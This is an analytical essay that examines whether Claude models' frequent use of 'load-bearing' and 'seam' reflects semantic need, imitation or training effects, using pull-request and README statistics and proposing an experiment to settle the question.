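|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 45% | 12.5% | 3.6 |
| Codex | 17.5% | 5.8% | 3.0 |
| Copilot | 7.8% | 5.2% | 1.5 |

Pfaffenberger considers this conclusive evidence that the word comes from Claude, but the figure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes that less clear. If few pull requests name more than one tool, 29.7% of the pull requests that mention "seam" name none of the three tools, compared with 76.5% of all pull requests. On that assumption, a pull request that named Claude Code was about nine times as likely to mention "seam" as one that named none of them, and one that named Codex was about eight times as likely. Agents may also write longer descriptions than people do, which gives any word more chances to appear.

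Many pull requests that name no tool probably came from agents too. Abraham's fast-growing group reached 45% of descriptions by mid-2026, while only 12.5% of the year's pull requests named Claude Code. The two samples may differ, but a gap that large suggests that much of the writing in this style came from unlabelled agents, other models or people who had picked it up.

### The argument that Claude needs the words

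Claude spends much of its time changing large programs, so it often has to identify which parts of a program other parts depend on and where it can safely change the program's behaviour. Engineers do the same work, but Pfaffenberger's search found only about 15,000 pull requests containing "seam" from all the years before 2026. Engineers either used other words for the idea or left it unstated.

The argument also depends on the words being good names for these ideas. Suppose a program contains a 50-millisecond delay that looks pointless but stops two processes from writing to the same file at once. "Required" is shorter than "load-bearing", but it could mean only that a rule demands the delay. "Load-bearing" conveys that something else would break without the delay, but not what would break. "The login page reads this cache" is only two words longer than "The cache is load-bearing", and it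 identifies what depends on the cache.

The case that "seam" reflects a learned concept is stronger because the word has a precise definition. In *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004), Michael Feathers defines a seam as a place where a programmer can alter a program's behaviour without editing the code at that place. For example, a function that sends invoices has a seam if it receives the mail service as an input, because a tester can give it a fake service that records messages instead of sending them. If the function sets up the real mail service itself, it still connects to the service, but the tester would normally have to edit the function to stop it sending real mail. "Boundary" and "interface" could describe both versions, but "seam" in Feathers's sense describes only the first.

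Claude doesn't seem to keep to that sense. Pfaffenberger describes it using "seam" for any point where two components connect, which Pfaffenberger would have called an "interface" or "contract". When asked why, Fable 5.1 cited Feathers's book. This is weak evidence that the habit came from the book, because a capable model would know the book even if the habit came from a reward. The book also can't justify uses broader than its definition.

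Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for Claude's style, gives a more general version of the argument in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*. Deng describes the style as using compact technical vocabulary to state fairly complicated relationships very concisely. Terms such as "gated on" and "byte-identical" already existed in technical fields, and Claude can draw on more of those fields than any one person knows. "Byte-identical" is more exact than "duplicate", for example, because two copies of a document can have the same words but different line endings. In this view, Claude seems to overuse such terms partly because each engineer knows only some of them.

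If Deng is right, precise terms from many fields should have become more common together. Deng's examples fit, but they are expressions that Deng had happened to notice. Pfaffenberger made a broader comparison between 4,319 READMEs, the introductory documents of software projects, from before 2025 and 1,047 from 2026 projects to which Claude Code had contributed. To separate style from subject, the method multiplied each word's score by

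e = (documents containing the word) / (total uses of the word)

"Agent" fell from 77 to 5.4, because READMEs that mention agents tend to mention them repeatedly. The highest-scoring words were then "every", "across" and "never", which are hardly technical terms. This gives Deng's account little support. However, the scores favour common words because there is more data for them, so a rare term could have increased by a larger factor and still ranked lower. The older projects also had at least 500 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), while the newer ones had no minimum, so some of the difference may come from comparing popular projects with obscure ones.

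Claude has described its own writing in similar terms. *Section 7*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model's assessment of itself. The model mentioned "a compression habit" and prose that assumes the reader shares its context. The summary lists "genuinely" and "wedge" among the model's verbal habits, but not "load-bearing" or "seam". The model had just read employees' discussions of it, so its assessment may mostly repeat their opinions.

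Compact terms also help only readers who understand them. Deng finds the style surprisingly difficult for people who haven't used coding agents much, and suggests that learning it saves them from repeatedly asking for explanations. If readers have to ask what "seam" means, the phrase it replaced would have been quicker to understand.

The largest gap in the argument is that Opus 4.6 presumably had the same technical vocabulary as Opus 4.7 but used "load-bearing" far less. Having a useful word available can't explain a sudden 24-fold increase in its use. Either the model's tendency to write compactly or its preference for this word must have changed.

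### The argument that training added them

Critics of the words argue that "required" or "boundary" would usually do. That would be a good reason to edit Claude's text, but it isn't enough to show a training artefact, since people also choose between synonyms without a strong reason. A better test is whether Claude uses "load-bearing" where nothing depends on the thing described, but none of the published counts separates those uses from ones where the word fits.

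Jadhav reports that Claude applies "load-bearing" to functions, paragraphs and, in one secondhand account, fictional characters, and argues that a metaphor used for everything no longer distinguishes anything. In information theory, calling one part in 20 load-bearing conveys log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, whereas calling half the parts load-bearing conveys only one bit. But the word can still be meaningful outside software, because an essay's conclusion can depend on one paragraph just as a program can depend on one file. People also choose the metaphor deliberately. *Load-Bearing Terms* (2026), an essay on deliberate vocabulary in leadership, adopts "load-bearing" as a name for an idea that academics had called "framing" and "sensegiving", on the grounds that the earlier names hadn't stuck. It also acknowledges that AI models had worn the word "shiny".

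The change between model versions is better evidence for an effect of training. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and 4.7 less than six months apart, and the number of dependencies in software didn't grow 24-fold in that time. A choice rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how much of the increase word choice could explain. If Opus 4.7 used "load-bearing" only where the idea came up, the idea must have come up at least 12 times per 10,000 words. If Opus 4.6 expressed the idea 15 times per 10,000 words, in any wording, its choice rate was about 3%, and a stronger preference for the word could account for the whole increase. If Opus 4.6 expressed it only three times per 10,000 words, a stronger preference could account for at most a sixfold increase. The remaining factor of four or more would have to come from expressing the idea more often or from stray uses.

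The timing of "seam" is harder to interpret. In Pfaffenberger's data, the weekly number of pull requests that mention it jumped after four Claude releases (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, then Fable 5) and eventually reached about 65,000. Pfaffenberger concludes that the habit began with Opus 4.6. But a new model also attracts users, who then submit more pull requests, and Anthropic released models so often in this period that almost any increase would have followed a release.

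Graphite's comparison avoids that problem by giving every model the same prompt and topics. According to Franzen, Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 did, while Opus 5.5 used "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5. An expression's frequency can therefore change 24-fold between versions even when the topics stay the same. Graphite also had Opus 5 score the articles for what Anthropic calls "mannered prose", which favours metaphor or flourish over direct expression. The score fell from 16.75 for Opus 5 to 10.57 for Opus 5.5, compared with 6.65 for human writers. "Load-bearing" and "seam" are both metaphors, so training against mannered prose could reduce them even if nobody targeted either word. Graphite hasn't established which training decisions caused the changes it found.

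If coding work created the need for these words, other companies' models should use them too. cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, thinks that GPT-5 and Gemma 4 write more normally, while models trained partly on Claude's output, such as Kimi K3, sound like Claude. That would suggest that models learn the words by imitation rather than from need. The high rate of "seam" in pull requests that name Codex suggests the opposite, but Codex's models may have picked up the word from the code they were reading. Pfaffenberger found that GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two other models wrote about seams after reading code that Claude had filled with the word. Adopting a codebase's vocabulary in this way doesn't require any training, and it can even be good practice. Eric Evans's 2003 book *Domain-Driven Design* recommends that a team use one strictly defined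 vocabulary in both conversation and code.

cmart doubts that human preferences produced the style, because centuries of readers rewarding compelling authors didn't move written English in that direction. But a rater who compares two answers for a minute judges differently from someone choosing a book, and training can amplify a preference too slight to change how authors write. cmart also notes that Anthropic's public writing doesn't sound like Claude, which makes it less likely that Claude learned the style from its developer's prose. Watermarking can't explain the growth. Google's scheme slightly reduces the variety between a model's answers, but in late August 2026 Gruber still described Claude's use of it as yet to begin.

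None of this evidence includes a probe, an ablation or a reward audit of either word, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained their overuse publicly. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* comes closest with a general entry, "Prose runs long and dense", in its list of behaviours that developers may want to correct with instructions. Jadhav reports that users who wrote instructions against "load-bearing" kept seeing it in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but people whose instructions worked had less reason to post about it.

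### A study that could decide

Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are the best models to compare for "load-bearing", because the largest reported change occurred between them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists both as current models, so outsiders can still run them side by side. Anthropic could add the base model and a checkpoint from each stage of training.

Each model would review the same 200 code changes and write 200 non-technical pieces, such as essays and stories, with each review or piece about 1,000 words long. The changes should date from before November 2022, so that engineers' original reviews can serve as a comparison. At the rates Jadhav reports, 400,000 words per model would contain about 20 uses of "load-bearing" by Opus 4.6 and 480 by Opus 4.7. If uses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two models' rates would run from about 15 to 38. The researcher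 would first remove both words from the code and its documentation, then repeat the reviews with "seam" inserted to measure how much the models copy it.

Engineers would label passages with the word blanked out and the code at hand. For "load-bearing", they would mark whether a passage conveys that something else would fail without the part, only that the part matters, or neither. For "seam", they would mark whether it describes a place where someone can change the behaviour without editing the code in that place, only a place where two components meet, or neither. Once the engineers had labelled every use of the words and a random sample of other passages, the researcher could split each model's rate into need, choice and stray uses.

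In code, a researcher can also check directly whether the words are accurate. For "load-bearing", the researcher can disable each part that a model described with the word and run the tests for the rest of the program, then do the same with parts of similar size that the model discussed without using it. The word is informative if the tests fail 80% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second, but almost uninformative if the second figure is 75%. To check "seam", a programmer would try to substitute a fake component without editing the code at that point.

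A reader test would measure whether the words are useful as well as accurate. Engineers would read a review containing "load-bearing", "essential" or a full explanation, then predict what would break if someone removed the part. If "load-bearing" is a useful compact label, engineers who read it should answer more accurately than those who read "essential" and more quickly than those who read the explanation.

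Anthropic would have to do the internal tests. For "load-bearing", it would look for features that represent dependence, features that represent importance in general, and features that promote the word itself. For "seam", it would look for features that represent a place where code can be substituted, features that represent a boundary, and features that promote the word, with the sewing sense as a control. The four kinds of text used for probes would help identify candidates, and suppressing each candidate feature would show whether it affects the output. Anthropic would then count the synonyms that replace the word and check whether the reviews still catch the same faults. If Opus 4.7 didn't start from the same base model as Opus 4.6, comparing checkpoints from Opus 4.7's training would be safer than comparing the two releases.

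To audit the reward, Anthropic would take answers that contain "load-bearing" and make two copies of each, replacing the word with "essential" in one and "other parts depend on this" in the other. A reward that scores the original above both copies favours the word. A reward that scores the original and the longer phrase equally, and both above "essential", favours the meaning. A reward that scores the original and "essential" equally, and both above the longer phrase, favours brevity. For "seam", the replacements would be "boundary" and "a place where a test can substitute its own code". A search of the example answers would show whether Opus 4.7 could have learned either word by imitation.

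| Explanation | Text and labels | Internal features | Rewards and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent semantic need | The idea comes up much more often, with a similar choice rate | The concept feature is active more often | No preference for the word over a phrase with the same meaning |
| Compact label | Uses are accurate, and readers do better with the word | Suppressing the say-the-word feature makes the text longer or vaguer | Rewards favour brevity or precision, and many technical terms rise together |
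| Training tied the word to a real idea | The idea comes up about as often, but the choice rate is much higher | The concept feature is equally active but raises the word's score more | A reward favours the word, or the example answers often use it for the idea |
| Training added the word without the idea | Many uses have the label "neither" | The say-the-word feature is active without the concept feature, and no synonym replaces the word | A reward favours the word, or the example answers use it where it doesn't fit |

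The two words may be overused for different reasons. "Seam" may depend more on what the model has just read. If most uses disappear once the word is removed from the code, copying would be the main explanation for them, rather than semantic need or a reward. Cleaning up the comments and documentation written by earlier models might then reduce the word's use more than changing the model's training would.
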